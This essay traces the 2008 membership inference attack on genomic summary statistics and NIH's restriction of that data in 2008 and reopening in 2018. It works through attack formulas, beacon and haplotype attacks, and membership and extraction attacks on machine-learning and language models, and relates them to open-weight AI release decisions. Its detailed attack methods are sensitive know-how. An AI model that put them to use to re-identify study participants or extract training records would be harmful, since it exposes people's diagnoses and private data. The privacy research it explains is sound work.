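# When should a demonstrated but unexploited inference attack change how AI models are released?

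## What is an inference attack, and what does it mean to release a model?

An inference attack is a way to learn something about an individual from material that describes a group. The material may be a table of averages from a medical study or a machine-learning model trained on many people's records. Although neither lists the people whose records were used, each record shifts the averages or the model slightly, and an attacker can sometimes detect the shift.

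When researchers show that such an attack works but there is no known misuse, whoever publishes the material faces a difficult decision about whether to restrict access. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) faced it in 2008 over statistics from genetic studies, and began requiring applications for access to them. *Access to Genomic Summary Results*, a page from NIH's genome institute (NHGRI), describes the restriction as a precaution while the agency assessed the science. About ten years later, NIH reopened access to most of the statistics. Developers who publish AI models now face much the same decision.

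### A small genetic study

The statistics came from genome-wide association studies, in which researchers survey the genomes of many people for variants that are more common in those with a disease than in those without it. Early studies had several thousand participants; according to NHGRI's *Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS)*, current ones have tens or hundreds of thousands.

Most of the variants are single nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs. A SNP is a place in the DNA where a single chemical letter differs between people, for example a T where most people have C. One person's genome contains roughly 4 to 5 million SNPs, according to MedlinePlus' *What are single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs)?* Since people have two copies of their DNA, a person usually carries the rarer letter at a given SNP zero, one or two times, so geneticists can write a genome as a long row of 0s, 1s and 2s.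 In *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets*, a review of attacks on genetic data, Thomas, Mackes and colleagues (2024) report that 30 to 80 statistically independent SNPs can be enough to single out one person.

The alternative letters at a SNP are its alleles. An allele's frequency, as NIH's *What are Genomic Summary Results* defines it, is the number of times the allele occurs divided by the total number of observations. Here is an invented study of 100 people with a disease and 100 without it, which gives 200 observations per group at each SNP:

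| SNP | Rarer letter | Frequency in people with the disease | Frequency in people without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | T | 84/200 = 0.42 | 50/200 = 0.25 | 0.0003 |
| B | G | 22/200 = 0.11 | 24/200 = 0.12 | 0.75 |
| C | A | 60/200 = 0.30 | 64/200 = 0.32 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this wide if the SNP had no connection with the disease. SNP A stands out, so a geneticist would look for a relevant gene nearby. The association doesn't show that the T causes anything.

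Frequencies and p-values are both summary statistics, and NIH calls the genetic kind genomic summary results. The rows of 0s, 1s and 2s behind them are individual-level data, which NIH usually shares only through controlled access, where applicants need approval and must accept conditions of use. Each participant in the invented study contributes 2 of the 200 letters in their group's column, so one person's presence changes a frequency by at most about one percentage point. With only three SNPs, changes that small can't be distinguished from chance variation. But a real table can include hundreds of thousands of SNPs, and the changes can be distinguished from chance when combined across all of them.

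### What an attacker can learn

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given person's record was in the data behind a statistic or a model. In *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026) describe it as a test in which the attacker has one person's record and the published material, and must say whether the record came from the dataset or belongs to someone else from the same population. The true-positive rate is the share of members the attack flags as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags as members.

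An attack that looks accurate can be useless if its false-positive rate is too high. Suppose someone tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom took part in a study, with an attack that correctly flags 80% of participants and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 80 participants and 495 non-participants, so any one flag is about six times as likely to be wrong as right.

An inference attack can violate a person's privacy even though the attacker must already hold that person's record, because membership of the group can itself be sensitive. If the published frequencies describe people with a stigmatised disease, placing a named person among them reveals a diagnosis that the genome alone may not. The same applies to models. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a patient whose clinical record helped to train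 a model for dosing a medicine. Knowing that the record was used can reveal that the patient has the disease the medicine treats. Thomas and colleagues list insurers, mortgage providers and employers among those who might misuse genetic information. NIH's *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs* (2019) rate the risk from summary results as very low, with more concern for small or isolated populations and for rare or stigmatising conditions.

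Researchers trace membership inference against models to the 2008 genomic attack, which Gaucher and colleagues call the first instance of the method. When Shokri and colleagues applied the method to neural networks eight years later, they described the problem as "essentially the same" as using statistics about a pool of data to detect an individual's data in it.

In attribute inference, an attacker uses known facts about a person to work out a sensitive one that is missing from the record. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published his genome but withheld a portion that bears on the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Thomas and colleagues recount that in 2009 researchers worked out the risk variants from nearby SNPs in the part he had published, because neighbouring variants tend to occur together. A model can similarly link what an attacker knows about someone to what the attacker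 wants to know.

People disagree about whether that wrongs those in the training data. Shokri and colleagues point to a model that captured a real relationship between patients' genes and the right dose of a drug. Anyone could use it to guess at any patient's genes, and the guesses were only 4% more accurate for patients whose records were in the training data. Leaving a person's record out would therefore have hardly protected them, which seems to me a fair point to consider in release decisions.

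[Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "For release decisions this is a fair point: leaving a person's record out would have protected that person hardly at all."]

Training-data extraction recovers all or part of actual training records. Language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which researchers prompted the model with many different openings, then used membership inference to identify which outputs came from the training set (NIST, 2025). Extraction can reveal email addresses, phone numbers and locations, though a model may attach them to the wrong person. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200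 books, measuring how likely each model was to continue a passage exactly for 50 tokens (words or fragments of words). Extraction is the most serious of these attacks because the attacker doesn't need to have the record beforehand, although NIST notes that attackers who know more can extract more.

### Weights, and the ways of releasing them

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions fit the data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and study it. Like a table of allele frequencies, the weights are computed from many records but do not list the individual records.

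Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights and users send queries, which the developer can log or limit. The developer can also switch the model off. Controlled access, modelled on the NIH's, would give the weights to approved applicants who accept conditions. Copies would leave the developer's control, but each would have a known and accountable holder. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, stresses that developers cannot recall a model after that, and that users can get around its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples). For privacy, this means that an attack invented five years from now will work on weights published today.

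An attacker who holds the weights can compute exactly how well the model predicts a given record, and models typically predict their training records better than others. There is also no host to round or trim the outputs or count the queries. NIST also cites work that reconstructed training examples from the parameters of simple classifiers, and an attack that extracted personal information from a model by fine-tuning it.

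Most membership inference attacks in the literature need only the ability to query the model. Shokri and colleagues ran theirs through the public interfaces of Google's and Amazon's services. Hosting a model instead of releasing its weights therefore doesn't prevent these attacks, and only the additional risk from releasing the weights should count against an open-weight release.

The genetic and AI cases can also overlap. Genomic language models learn from DNA sequences much as chatbots learn from text. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) identifies models fine-tuned on DNA from small groups of people as especially vulnerable.

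### Theoretical, demonstrated, exploited

An attack is theoretical when there is an argument that it should work under stated assumptions. Gaucher and colleagues prove such a result for a curator who holds *d* measurements on each of *n* people, scaled so that every measurement has a standard deviation of 1, and publishes estimates of the averages with a typical error of α. If *d* is larger than *n*, and α is far below √*d*/*n*, an attack exists that very probably identifies at least one true member, while its chance of flagging any given non-member is at most 1/(2*n*). This holds however the curator adds the error. With 1,000 people and a million measurements, √*d*/*n* equals 1, so the curator would need errors approaching the natural spread between individuals to avoid this result. The proof assumes that the measurements are independent, which neighbouring SNPs are not, and that the attacker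 knows the population's true averages, which real attackers have to estimate.

A demonstrated attack is one that researchers have shown to work, on test data or on a real release. Thomas and colleagues found 42 studies that demonstrated attacks on genetic data. Demonstrated attacks vary widely in how well they work. Shokri and colleagues attacked models trained on retail transactions with Google's service and reached a median accuracy of 94%, where guessing would score 50%. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) applied one of the strongest known attacks to language models of up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

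Demonstrations can also become outdated. One team identified five out of ten anonymous participants in a genome project using public genealogy databases. Two such databases have since closed, although Thomas and colleagues think an attacker could still attempt a similar attack with those that remain.

An exploited attack is one that someone has used outside research, against real people or for gain. NIST documents real cases of poisoning, in which attackers tamper with the data a model learns from, including a campaign of millions of emails against Gmail's spam filter. Its discussion of privacy attacks has no comparable list, but that is weak evidence of safety, since someone who uses an attack to confirm a person's diagnosis has no reason to announce it. Criminal investigators have identified people through relatives' DNA in genealogy databases, but this does not count as an exploited inference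 attack here, because they started from an individual's DNA and a ban on publishing averages would not have stopped them.

### What a release decision has to weigh

Most people first ask about evidence of exploitation, which includes both known misuse and the chance that misuse would be detected. This evidence can't settle a release decision alone. A publisher who waits for a victim before restricting a model acts too late, but restricting every model that researchers can attack would mean restricting a great many.

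Restricting a release can hold back research and patient care. Allele frequencies help doctors interpret genetic tests, because a variant that is very common among healthy people is unlikely to be the cause of a patient's rare disorder. NIH adds that open summary results let scientists check one another's findings and reduce the need to request individual-level data, so restricting summary results can increase demand for the riskier individual-level data. Withholding a model's weights hurts people who need to examine or adapt the model and cannot do so through a host.

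Mitigation maturity is how far a defence has been tested against strong attacks, at the scale in use and with known drawbacks. Genomic "beacons" show why this testing matters. A beacon answers only yes or no when asked whether a particular variant is present in a study group. Researchers showed that a few queries can be enough to tell whether a person whose genome they know is in the group, even though each answer seems to reveal almost nothing.

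## How did the 2008 attack find one person in a table of averages?

The attack began as a forensic method. When many people touch a surface, their DNA mixes, and in 2008 forensic laboratories struggled to tell whether a suspect had contributed to such a mixture if the suspect's share was below about 10%. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that a laboratory could identify someone whose share was around 0.1% by using a chip that reads hundreds of thousands of SNPs.

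The paper discusses genetic studies only at the end. A table of allele frequencies also describes a mixture, to which every participant has contributed equally, so the same test should work on it. Geneticists had assumed that pooling people's data hid the individuals. NIH restricted access to its tables in response to the paper.

### One person and two averages

The test compares three sets of numbers covering the same SNPs. *Y* is the person's own frequency of a given letter, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on whether they carry zero, one or two copies. *M* is the letter's frequency in the mixture or study. *Pop* is its frequency in a reference group, meaning other people of similar ancestry. At each SNP the attacker computes

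*D* = |*Y* − *Pop*| − |*Y* − *M*|

The first term is the person's distance from the reference group and the second is their distance from the study. *D* is therefore positive when the person is closer to the study.

Suppose a letter has a frequency of 0.300 in the reference group and 0.305 in the study. For someone with two copies, *D* is 0.700 − 0.695, or +0.005. For someone with none it is 0.300 − 0.305, or −0.005. Neither figure means much alone, since any 1,000 people will differ from the wider population by this much through chance. The attacker therefore combines all the SNPs into one score:

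*T* = mean(*D*) / (SD(*D*) / √*s*)

Here *s* is the number of SNPs, about 500,000 on the chips Homer and colleagues used, and SD(*D*) is the standard deviation of *D* across SNPs. If the person is in neither group, *T* should be close to 0 and exceed 1.64 only about 5% of the time. A participant's *T* should be much higher.

The score works because averaging over many SNPs cancels out most of the chance differences but preserves the participant's own contribution. In a study of 1,000 people, at SNPs where the letter's true frequency is 0.3, a participant pulls *M* towards their own genotype by about 0.0003 on average. Chance variation in who else enrolled moves *M* by about 0.01, roughly 35 times as much, so the pull is undetectable at any one SNP. But chance raises *D* at some SNPs and lowers it at others, while the participant's pull always raises it. Averaging over 50,000 independent SNPs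 divides the chance part by √50,000, or about 224, which leaves less than 0.00005, under a sixth of the participant's 0.0003 pull.

### The laboratory mixtures

Homer and colleagues tested the method on DNA from volunteers of European ancestry in HapMap, a public catalogue of human genetic variation. They made one pool from 41 people and another from 47, with an equal amount of DNA from each person. They also made several two-person mixtures in which one person supplied 10% or 1% of the DNA. For the hardest tests, they diluted the pools with DNA from 184 other people, so that each pool supplied as little as 5% of the final mixture, or roughly 0.1% per volunteer.

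In every mixture of more than 40 people, the test identified all the volunteers who had contributed and flagged nobody else. In the two-person mixtures, it also flagged contributors' relatives, whose scores fell between those of contributors and strangers. The test separated the groups as well with 50,000 SNPs as with 504,605. In simulated mixtures of up to 1,000 people, 10,000 to 50,000 SNPs were enough to detect a person who contributed between 10% and 0.1% of the DNA.

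A published table should be an easier target than these mixtures, because the chip measures a mixture's frequencies with some error, while a study calculates the table's frequencies from each participant's genotype.

However, Homer and colleagues never tried the method on someone who was in neither the mixture nor the reference group. This is a serious gap, because almost everyone an attacker might test is in neither. For each mixture, the reference group consisted of the HapMap volunteers who were not in it, so the "non-members" in the test were all in the reference group, and their own DNA pulled *D* downwards.

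### Why the size of the study matters

Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, worked out how well such an attack can do under ideal conditions. Its power depends on *m*/*N*, the number of independent SNPs divided by the number of people in the study. To reach a chosen false-positive rate α and true-positive rate 1−β, the attacker needs

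*m*/*N* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>1−β</sub>)²

where the *z* values convert the two rates into standard deviations on a bell curve. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% true-positive rate they are 1.64 and 0.84, so the required ratio is about 6. For a false-positive rate of one in a million and a true-positive rate of 99%, it is about 50.

The attacker can't raise *m* indefinitely by reading more SNPs, because neighbouring SNPs partly repeat one another. Visscher and Hill estimate that the whole genome contains the equivalent of about 50,000 independent ones. That gives a ratio of 50 for a study of 1,000 people and 0.5 for a study of 100,000. Putting these ratios into the formula gives the following true-positive rates:

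| People in the study | *m*/*N* | True-positive rate at 5% false positives | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 72% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 17% | 0.9% |

The attacker finds almost everyone in the smallest study but, when tolerating only 0.1% false positives, misses more than 99% of participants in the largest. Many current studies are large enough to be poor targets, at least for this attack. But *N* is the number of people behind a particular column of frequencies, so a very large study that publishes separate figures for 800 patients with a rare disease exposes those patients about as much as a small study would.

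The table is also calculated as if the attacker knew the population's true frequencies. A real attacker estimates them from a reference group of *N*\* people, which multiplies the ratio by *N*\*/(*N* + *N*\*). A reference group the same size as the study halves the ratio, and with no reference group the attack has almost no power.

Visscher and Hill also replaced Homer's score with better ones. One is a likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the person's genotype under the study's frequencies by its probability under the population's. For someone with two copies of the letter in the earlier example, the ratio is (0.305/0.300)², or about 1.03, very slight evidence of membership. The attacker adds the logarithms of these ratios across all SNPs. In a study of 1,000 people, participants score about +25 on average and outsiders about −25, with a standard deviation of 7, so the two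 groups hardly overlap. In a study of 100,000, the averages are +0.25 and −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.7, so most scores could belong to either group.

Two other teams used likelihoods in the same year. Jacobs, Yeager and colleagues (2009) built a statistic from genotype frequencies (the shares of people with zero, one and two copies) that could also detect participants' close relatives and infer whether a participant was in the disease group. Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues (2009), in *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool*, used the likelihood ratio to put an upper bound on detection. No other test on the same independent SNPs can find more participants than the likelihood-ratio test at the same false-positive rate, so a data holder can work out how many SNPs it can publish before the best attack becomes effective. They offered this analysis as guidance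 for researchers who want to release a limited number of SNPs.

### False positives on real data

In *Needles in the Haystack* (2009), Braun, Rowe and colleagues ran the test Homer and colleagues had left out. They took genotypes from a breast cancer study of 1,145 patients and 1,142 women without the disease, set aside 100 women from each group, and computed frequencies from the rest. They then applied Homer's score to everyone, using a threshold meant to give 5% false positives.

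The score put 2,083 of the 2,087 remaining women in the correct group, but it also wrongly flagged 69% of the 200 women who were in neither. It did worse on people from outside the study, flagging about 94% of 90 HapMap volunteers who were also Americans of European descent and all 90 volunteers from the Yoruba, a West African population.

Mismatched ancestry explains part of this. If a person comes from a slightly different population than the two groups, *D* no longer averages exactly zero, and the formula for *T* multiplies any such offset by √*s*, which is nearly 700 for the 481,000 SNPs in this test. A difference too small to matter at one SNP can therefore produce a very large score. The other main cause is that neighbouring SNPs are correlated, but the formula treats each one as separate evidence. It therefore understates how much outsiders' scores vary, and too many of those scores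 land beyond the threshold.

Unequal group sizes can also bias Homer's score, because the larger group represents the population more accurately and a stranger will usually be closer to it. When Visscher and Hill simulated a study of 1,000 people and a reference group of 100, Homer's score flagged 99.4% of non-members at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, while their own regression method flagged 6.5%. Better statistics can correct for group size, and Visscher and Hill describe ways to adjust for correlated SNPs, but statistics can do much less about ancestry. Visscher and Hill see little point in running the test without a reference group from the same population.

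Braun and colleagues reduced the errors by using 50,000 SNPs spread evenly across the genome. The false-positive rate among the 200 women fell to 21%, and the score still identified 96.3% of members. A much stricter threshold cut the false-positive rate to 0.5%, but the score then identified only 36.3% of members.

The attack can still work. In the full test, members' scores were clearly separate from those of the 200 outsiders, but it was hard to know where to set the threshold between them. An attacker could find it by experiment with genotypes from enough well-matched outsiders, though such people are hard to find. When Braun and colleagues set the threshold using the HapMap volunteers of European descent, they still misclassified half of the 200 women.

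An attacker who already knows that someone took part has a much easier task, because they only need to work out which group the person was in. The score sorted the 2,087 women almost perfectly, which shows how easily it can be used for this. Someone who knew that a colleague had joined the breast cancer study could learn from her DNA whether she had joined as a patient, and *Needles in the Haystack* notes that a relative's DNA would also work.

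### How much a positive result proves

As the earlier example of 10,000 people showed, a positive result proves little when few of the people tested are members. The problem remains even with a much more accurate attack. Suppose a study has 1,000 participants and an attacker has the genotypes of a million people, including all the participants. The attack has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is about what Visscher and Hill's formula gives for a study of this size with a reference group of 800. It would flag 950 participants and 999 other people, so slightly more than half of the people flagged were never in the study.

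Now suppose the attacker already thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person took part, perhaps because the person attended a clinic that enrolled half its patients. If the same attack flags this person, the probability that they took part rises to about 99.9%. The attack is therefore very good for confirming a suspicion about one person, though poor for searching a population for participants.

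The attack is also much worse at confirming a suspicion when it has the error rates that Braun and colleagues measured. With 96.3% true positives and 21% false positives, a positive result would raise an attacker's confidence that someone is in the data from 50% to only about 82%. They calculated that an attacker would need to start at 66% to reach 90%.

The base rate protects people less as attacks improve. Under ideal conditions, a study of 1,000 people allows a true-positive rate of 99% with one false positive per million. An attacker searching the same million people would then find 990 participants and wrongly flag about one other person. Braun and colleagues did much worse than this on real genotypes, and a real list of a million people would include participants' parents, children and siblings, who would also score well above zero. Still, a data holder who relies on the base rate is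 assuming that the attacker will calibrate the test badly.

### What the attacker must already have

The attacks described so far require the published frequencies, a well-matched reference group, and the genotype of the target or a close relative at thousands of SNPs. Thomas and colleagues think many of the attack's assumptions probably fail in practice.

Because the attacker needs the person's genotype, people have also questioned how much harm the attack can add. *Federated discovery and sharing of genomic data using Beacons* (2019), a paper on the query services described earlier, argues that anyone able to attempt re-identification has probably already committed a more harmful breach by obtaining the person's DNA data. That argument is fair when the attacker stole the data, but many people upload their genotypes to public sites such as GEDmatch and OpenSNP without revealing which medical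 studies they have joined. The same paper accepts that membership can disclose facts such as HIV status.

Later attacks weakened these requirements, starting with what the data holder has to publish. In 2015 Suyash Shringarpure and Carlos Bustamante of Stanford University showed that an attacker could detect whether a person is in a genomic beacon, which gives only yes-or-no answers. People had assumed that beacons were safe because the known attacks needed frequencies. *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service* (Al Aziz, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. The attacker asks about variants that the target is known to carry. If the target is in the beacon, every answer should be yes, apart from occasional sequencing errors. If not, the answer is yes only when somebody else in the beacon carries the variant. The attacker then uses a likelihood ratio to compare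 how well the two explanations fit all the answers.

Rare variants make this very efficient. If a variant accounts for one in 10,000 copies in the population, a beacon of 1,000 people that doesn't include the target has about an 18% chance of including at least one carrier. Three yes answers for three unrelated variants this rare would happen by luck only about 0.6% of the time, but a single no nearly rules the target out.

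In simulations, Shringarpure and Bustamante needed 5,000 queries to detect a person, or a relative, in a beacon of 1,000 people. For a beacon built from 65 real European genomes, 250 SNPs were enough. They did not choose variants by rarity. *The Portuguese Beacon* (2026), which describes a more recent service, credits a later team with improving the attack by asking about the rarest variants first. An attacker can't do this with a fixed table, because the publisher has already decided which SNPs to include. *Anonymization* (2024), a review of privacy methods, gives this as one reason fixed summary statistics are generally harder to attack than systems that answer queries.

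### Attacks without the target's genome

Bu, Wang and Tang (2021), in *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data*, removed the need for the target's genome. A haplotype is a run of neighbouring variants that people usually inherit together. A stretch of DNA with 50 SNPs could have 2⁵⁰ versions, but fewer than 100 typically occur in people, and public databases list most of them. An attacker can therefore work backwards from the published frequencies to the haplotypes that must have produced them.

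Suppose a stretch of DNA has several known haplotypes. P has rare letters at sites 1 and 2, Q has one at site 1 only, and the rest have neither. A study of 50 people, who have 100 copies of the stretch between them, reports that the rare letters have frequencies of 3% at site 1 and 1% at site 2. Only P has the rare letter at site 2, so exactly one of the 100 copies is P. The other two copies with the rare letter at site 1 must be Q. The attacker has learned that P is present without having anyone's genome. If P is rare enough, it may point to one person or family.

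Bu and colleagues tried this on a mock study of 500 genomes from a public collection. They looked for 1,350 haplotypes that were in the study but rare enough that each had less than a 10% chance of appearing there. With allele frequencies, their program finished its calculations for only 503 haplotypes but detected all of them. With yes-or-no answers, it finished all 1,350 and detected 48%. Each version also wrongly reported about 10% of 297 absent haplotypes as present. For haplotypes this rare, a 10% false-positive rate means that many detections would be wrong, for the same reason as in the million-person search.

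The test also favored the attacker. The list of known haplotypes came from the full public collection of 2,147 genomes, which included the 500 in the mock study. A real study would contain haplotypes that no public database lists. Bu and colleagues addressed this in part by deleting one haplotype from the list for each of 484 stretches of DNA and trying to reconstruct it from the frequencies. Their method produced confident reconstructions for 161 of the 484, and all 161 were correct.

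To identify the carrier of a haplotype, an attacker would have to match it to a second source, such as another study with the same rare haplotype or a database that links DNA to people. The 2021 method therefore still needs outside information, but at a later step.

Saleem, Cicek and Sav (2025), in *Beacon Reconstruction Attack*, went further and tried to reconstruct the genotypes of everyone in a beacon. Their program randomly assigns variants to people, then repeatedly adjusts the assignments to fit the beacon's answers and the known correlations between SNPs. For a beacon of 50 people and 1,000 SNPs, it reached an F1 score of 70%, against 45% for a simpler method that ignored the correlations. (F1 combines the share of true variants found with the share of assignments that were correct.) The beacon was small and the reconstructions contain many errors, but Saleem and colleagues could still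 use them to run membership attacks on other beacons. An attacker could therefore use one beacon to obtain the genotypes that earlier attacks needed to start with, though not the names.

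## Why were the genomic statistics withdrawn in 2008 and restored in 2018?

On 25 August 2008, four days before Homer and colleagues published their paper, NIH removed the summary statistics of individual genetic studies from its public databases. The databases were dbGaP, an archive of studies that link genes to diseases and traits, and a National Cancer Institute collection on genetic markers of cancer risk. In a fact sheet three days later, NIH (2008) explained the decision and reported that the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in England and the Broad Institute in Boston had withdrawn similar data.

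Researchers could still get the files, but they now had to apply, as they already did for individual-level data. According to Scudellari's news report from the time, *NIH reins in genome access*, applicants had to accept a confidentiality agreement and received access to one dataset for a stated purpose and period. A year earlier, NIH had announced a policy of releasing such statistics without restrictions.

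### What NIH knew in August 2008

NIH said it withdrew the statistics to protect the privacy of research participants, whom the new method could detect in pooled data. In the fact sheet, NIH wrote that it knew of no one using the method to compromise its data, and gave reasons to think the danger was limited. An attacker would first need at least 10,000 of a person's SNPs, few people outside research used the technology for reading that many, and the databases contained no names.

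One of these reassurances was weaker than it sounded, because an attacker could still learn a participant's diagnosis. NIH wrote that an attacker would learn only that a profile was in the dataset, and could then associate it with the dataset's characteristics, such as belonging to the disease group.

The scientific evidence was one paper. Its senior author, David Craig, had worked with NIH early on about its implications, and Scudellari quotes him as saying that NIH took the matter very seriously "even though it really sounds kind of farfetched". NIH couldn't yet know how often the method would flag the wrong person, because Braun and colleagues published their test on outsiders more than a year later.

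Acting on so little evidence was still defensible. NIH could restore the files if the attack turned out to be weak, but it could never retrieve copies that people downloaded while it waited. It already couldn't retrieve copies from before 25 August. NIH's bigger fault was not planning how the restriction would end. It promised to keep following the field, but its fact sheet set no review date and didn't describe what evidence would justify restoring access.

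### The debate of 2009

In October 2009 *PLoS Genetics*, which had published the attack, ran the analyses by Braun and colleagues and by Visscher and Hill. Alongside them it printed *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*, by Church, Heeney and colleagues (2009), a set of five short opinion pieces on what to do next. The journal's editors reported that some people thought NIH had acted too late to save public trust, while others thought it had overreacted to a minimal risk.

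Bruce Weir, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, concluded that the new calculations confirmed "the wisdom of restricting access" to the frequencies. The calculations do support restricting access for small studies, but Weir also noted that telling members from non-members takes a large number of SNPs, a small study, or both. By Visscher and Hill's formula, the attack misses most participants in a very large study. The calculations therefore supported closing some tables and leaving others open, but none of the five pieces proposed sorting studies by size.

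Weir also summarised Braun and colleagues' work as showing high specificity, meaning few false positives, but possibly more missed members. That describes their results only at the much stricter threshold they tried. At the usual threshold, they found many false positives and few missed members.

Martin Bobrow, a medical geneticist at Cambridge, wanted to keep the restrictions for the time being. He thought they could stay indefinitely if applying for access didn't become too burdensome and someone enforced the conditions. He also wanted clear legal penalties for deliberately re-identifying people, professional codes with real sanctions for scientists, and a public discussion of the named genetic data that hospitals and companies hold. The attack has little power without such data.

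A ban on re-identification would be hard to enforce because anyone with the files and a person's genotype can run the test unnoticed on a private computer. Bobrow conceded that no country's law would stop an attacker abroad. He argued that the law would still deter insurers, police and state agencies in the participant's own country from using the result, and that without such users there was little risk of harm. This argument is strong for insurers, which have a business to lose, but weak for a relative or an employer who quietly acts on what they have learned.

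The Public Population Project in Genomics (P3G), an international consortium, proposed permits instead. A scientist would prove once that they worked for a recognised institution, accept an international code of conduct, and then use a personal ID to enter any participating database. Anyone who broke the code would lose access to all of them. The scheme would have spared honest researchers repeated applications. But it vetted people by their employer, and its penalty would deter only those who needed the databases again. Many countries would also have had to agree to it.

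George Church, a Harvard geneticist, doubted that a signature controls what happens to data. Employers vet people with defence clearances far more closely than NIH vets researchers, yet even these people sometimes take classified files out of secure areas. He argued that as more researchers gain access, one of them is more likely to decide that passing the data on is ethical, or merely convenient. Restrictions would also shut out computer scientists and others from outside the original field, and he expected many of the insights to come from them.

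Church proposed instead that studies stop promising anonymity. Volunteers would agree to full disclosure, but only after scoring 100% on a test of what that involved. He feared that one well-publicised leak from a study with poorly informed participants could set the field back, as the 1999 death of a trial participant had set back gene therapy.

This proposal is attractive because it doesn't depend on the attack being weak. But it couldn't help the people already in NIH's files, who had joined on other terms. It might also make study samples less representative, since people willing to publish their genomes may differ from those who aren't. A genome also reveals information about relatives who never agreed to share it, which Church acknowledged by suggesting that families should be involved.

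Catherine Heeney and four colleagues at Oxford based their argument on public trust. They thought the danger came from people outside research, who are not bound by its ethics and can combine genetic data with genealogies, company databases and anything else online. Insurers and lenders already used inferences to make decisions about people. They argued that researchers could no longer honestly promise absolute confidentiality, and that carrying on as if nothing had changed would take the public's support for granted.

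That is a strong argument about what to tell volunteers, but a weaker one for restricting access to summary statistics. The Oxford group's main examples were surnames inferred from Y chromosomes and the gap in James Watson's published genome. Both started from an individual's DNA, so restricting summary statistics would have prevented neither. Researchers can also lose trust by locking away data that people gave to help others.

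Bobrow and P3G said that, in hindsight, the attack should have been predictable from ordinary statistics. By the end of 2009, Visscher and Hill had shown how to calculate which tables were exposed and by how much. Bobrow hoped that another 12 months would bring enough clarity for a proportionate long-term response, but NIH took nine years. A lack of theory doesn't explain most of that delay.

### The 2014 policy

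In August 2014 NIH issued its Genomic Data Sharing Policy, which covers the large-scale genomic research it funds, generally studies of at least 100 people. The policy has unrestricted and controlled tiers, and summary results stayed in the controlled tier.

Under the controlled-access rules in NIH (2014), a Data Access Committee compares the proposed research with the limits the submitting institution has set on the data's use, based on participants' consent forms. Approval lasts a year and can be renewed. The researcher and an official of their institution both sign an agreement not to identify participants or sell the data, to share the data only with the people named in the request, and to report violations.

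Some public commenters on the draft thought that controlled access held back research unnecessarily, and others thought it protected participants too little. In its replies, NIH (2014) disclosed that some users had broken the rules by passing data to unapproved researchers, as Church had predicted, or by using data for projects they hadn't described. NIH had discovered the violations before the research was finished, and reported that no participants had been harmed. Nothing in its account suggests that any of the working scientists responsible was trying to identify a participant.

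NIH adopted part of what Church and the Oxford group had asked for. It wrote that stripping the names from clinical specimens and generating data from them without consent was "no longer ethically tenable". For new studies, it expected researchers to get explicit consent for future use and broad sharing, and it agreed that they should tell volunteers about the risk of re-identification. It did not ask for new consent for older specimens, because contacting people again would be practically and ethically difficult.

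It also let researchers submit a single request for all the controlled summary results available for general research use. They still needed an institution's signature and a committee's approval to see a table of allele frequencies.

### The click-through that NIH proposed and dropped

NIH's genome institute held a workshop in 2016 on the risks and benefits of sharing summary data, and NIH asked for public views early the next year. NIH's *Accessing Genomic Summary Results* (2017) reports that many respondents saw little risk in open access but wanted extra protection for studies of isolated populations and of rare or stigmatising traits.

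In September 2017 NIH proposed a tier between the other two, called rapid access. A user would click to accept an agreement and then get the data without waiting for a committee. Results from sensitive studies would stay under controlled access.

Three associations of US universities, AAU, APLU and COGR, endorsed a tier in which users affirm a statement about responsible use (*Proposed Update to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy's Access Model*). Jeffrey Barrett of the Wellcome Trust Sanger Institute disagreed in a comment that NIH (2022) compiled. He argued that this click-through would make it harder to redistribute the statistics through other websites and wouldn't meaningfully reduce any risk.

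Barrett had the better argument. A click-through agreement gives NIH a rule to enforce, but someone who intends to misuse the data will accept it like everyone else. NIH would also have had to either forbid other sites from republishing the tables, which would defeat much of the purpose of opening them, or let people get the tables there without accepting the agreement.

On 1 November 2018, NIH dropped the rapid-access tier and moved most summary results to unrestricted access, according to UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy for the Management of Genomics Summary*. NIH kept the 2014 policy's instruction that users of unrestricted data not try to identify participants, but did not require users to affirm it before downloading.

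### Sensitive studies

NIH kept the other half of its proposal, which lets the institution that submits a study designate it as sensitive. The study's summary results then stay under controlled access on the same terms as the individual-level data. In 2019, NIH advised institutions to consider this designation if they had substantive concerns about individual privacy or harm to a group.

Under NIH's fuller guidance for its own laboratories (NIH, 2026), a study counts as sensitive if its participants come from isolated regions, or have rare or potentially stigmatising traits, and this could increase the risk to their privacy or confidentiality. The investigator proposes the type of access when planning the research, an ethics board decides whether it is appropriate, and the laboratory's scientific director or a delegate signs the certification. NIH also suggests consulting the communities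 concerned where possible, since many may want their data widely shared.

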